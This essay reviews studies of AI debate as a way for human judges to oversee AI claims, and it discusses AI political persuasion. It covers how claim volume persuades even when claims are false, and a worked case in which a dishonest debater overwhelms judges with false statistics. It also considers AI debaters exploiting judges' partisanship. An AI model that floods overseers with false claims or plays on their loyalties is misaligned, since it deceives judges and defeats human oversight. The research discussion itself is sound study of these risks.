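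Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when she has to revise an existing belief. This fits Tappin and McKay's finding that policy information weakens the effect of party cues. A judge of a debate about Medicaid will need both kinds of help. She may know nothing about the bill's income limits, so the debate can inform her much as it informed judges who could not see the story being debated. But she probably already has a view on whether the government should pay for health care, and the newer studies are a better guide to how far a debate will shift that view.

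### How much text the judges read

Bullock's participants spent about 205 to 210 seconds on their article. At the same reading speed, people could read each of the recent debates in roughly three minutes.

| Text | Number of words | Reading time at the pace of Bullock's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock's article | 627 to 647 | About 3½ minutes |
| The antibody debate in Rahman and colleagues | About 500, without the judge's questions | Under 3 minutes |
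| Debates in Carro and colleagues | At most 600 | Just over 3 minutes |
| The AI's side of a typical conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | About 1,900 | About 10 minutes |

Rahman and colleagues' sessions took 11 minutes on average, but much of that time must have gone on tasks other than following the debate. Judges had to write at least 50 characters of feedback in each round, rate their confidence twice and explain their verdict. These tasks may have helped them, because writing a question requires some thought about what is still unclear. But the sessions don't show that people can stay attentive through 11 minutes of continuous argument.

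These studies can't show what happens in a debate of several thousand words. Carro and colleagues kept each turn under 100 words to hold the judges' attention. They asked an uncontroversial question about the material and excluded people who got it wrong or finished too quickly. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses, but they removed some of the others at random to balance the groups. Rahman and colleagues also discarded unusually fast sessions.

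These exclusions make sense for testing whether debate works for people who read it, but they remove skimmers, who might be the most likely to fall back on a party label. Neither procedure included a recall test like Bullock's, so a judge could have reached the right verdict from a single memorable fact, such as Concorde's first passenger flight. Fatigue may also have affected Rahman and colleagues' judges, who averaged nearly nine debates each, or more than an hour and a half of work. The overall accuracy figures don't show whether their later verdicts were worse.

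Longer AI texts hold some people's attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults could stop after two exchanges and still collect their full payment, but conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. However, these participants could steer the conversation towards whatever interested them, which someone who only reads a transcript cannot do.

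### Why more claims persuade, even when some are false

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuade people best by giving them a lot of information. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, they had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight instructions. One was only to be as persuasive as possible, and others were to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present facts and evidence.

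The instruction to present facts and evidence changed opinion the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The researchers also counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims tended to change opinion more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of opinion change. The researchers didn't assign the number of claims directly, so this figure may partly reflect other features of the conversations.

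Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. This is compatible with Boudreau and MacKenzie's result, because their inequality graphs engaged people's values by giving them new facts. A model that concentrates on moral language may offer fewer facts.

The danger is that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues, working with fact-checkers, assessed 466,769 claims and found this pattern throughout. One plausible reason is that a model pushed to make more factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

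In the later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when it could write freely and about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater. The limit reduced its effect on opinion by 4.2 points. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

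The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt it had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The researchers offer three possible explanations for the effect of volume. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one claim that a particular person cares about, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. If the last explanation is right, a detailed text would persuade through a shortcut, much as a party label does. A judge could then follow the longer case against her party's position without having examined either side, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that policy content had outweighed partisanship.

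Volume also affected how good the arguments seemed. When the researchers limited the AI, ratings of its arguments' strength fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly three times the fall in its effect on opinion. This is a problem for organisers who want to ask judges which side argued better, because the question might reduce the influence of party loyalty but increase the influence of volume.

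Debate should help because an opponent can identify a false claim that the judge would have missed, but correcting a claim can take more words than making it. Suppose each side has 300 words, a false statistic takes 15 words and a convincing correction takes 45. A dishonest debater could make 20 false claims, and the honest one could answer only six of them, with 30 words left for her own case. Correcting one or two might be enough if the judge then distrusts the rest. If the judge counts the unanswered claims instead, the dishonest debater will win. Carro and colleagues used word limits to prevent either side from writing more than the other, but they didn't vary the number of claims, so their results can't show which kind of judge is more common.

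The effects of one-sided persuasion also fade, but this doesn't protect a judge who gives her verdict immediately. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Political questions without an answer key

Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because many have no objective answer. A debate on such a topic could show whether judges change their minds, but not whether they judge better. In the experiments, 83 of the 324 judges changed their answer after reading a debate. According to the answer key, 58 of them moved to the right answer and 25 moved away from it. If the question had been whether a state should expand Medicaid, the researchers would have known only that about a quarter of the judges had switched sides.

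The finding that an opponent protects people from a misleading adviser probably applies to the factual parts of a political debate. Whether a bill would add $200 million to a state's budget is much like the questions in the COVID-19 study. But if both debaters accept the cost and disagree about whether health coverage is worth it, neither is lying, so the advantage that debate is supposed to give the honest side disappears.

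The judge's existing opinion may also shape her view of the debaters. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), whom Carro and colleagues cite, found that prior beliefs influence how people rate everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments does. An organiser can check a judge's past verdicts on factual questions against known answers and stop using her if she is often wrong, but there is no comparable check for questions of values.

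An AI debater that knew the judge's politics could try to exploit them. The evidence so far suggests that tailoring arguments to the listener has modest effects. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal information about the listener, including party affiliation in one version, and these models were only 0.4 points more persuasive. Rahman and colleagues told debaters about the judge's beliefs only when the judge was another AI system imitating a person. Judge accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters had this information and 77.3% when they didn't. Neither experiment tested the most obvious tactic, which is telling a Democrat that Democrats support the debater's side.

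No published experiment appears to have placed a party endorsement inside an AI debate or conversation. With a small change to existing designs, researchers could write a debate about a bill, show some judges the parties' real votes and others the reversed votes, and ask everyone which policy they prefer and who argued better. If they also varied the debate's length, they could test directly whether more text weakens the endorsement's effect.

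The closest evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports an experiment in which people talked with an AI and then chose between a conservative and a liberal position. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the side they usually oppose when the AI argued for it. An AI that presented both sides had no detectable effect compared with no conversation. If half of the people would otherwise have chosen the conservative position, the result is compatible with the two-sided AI lowering that share by up to 4 percentage points or raising it by up to 6.

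We would expect roughly this if two well-matched cases cancel out, but Democrats and Republicans might also have moved in opposite directions, with each group accepting the arguments from the conversation that suited its side.
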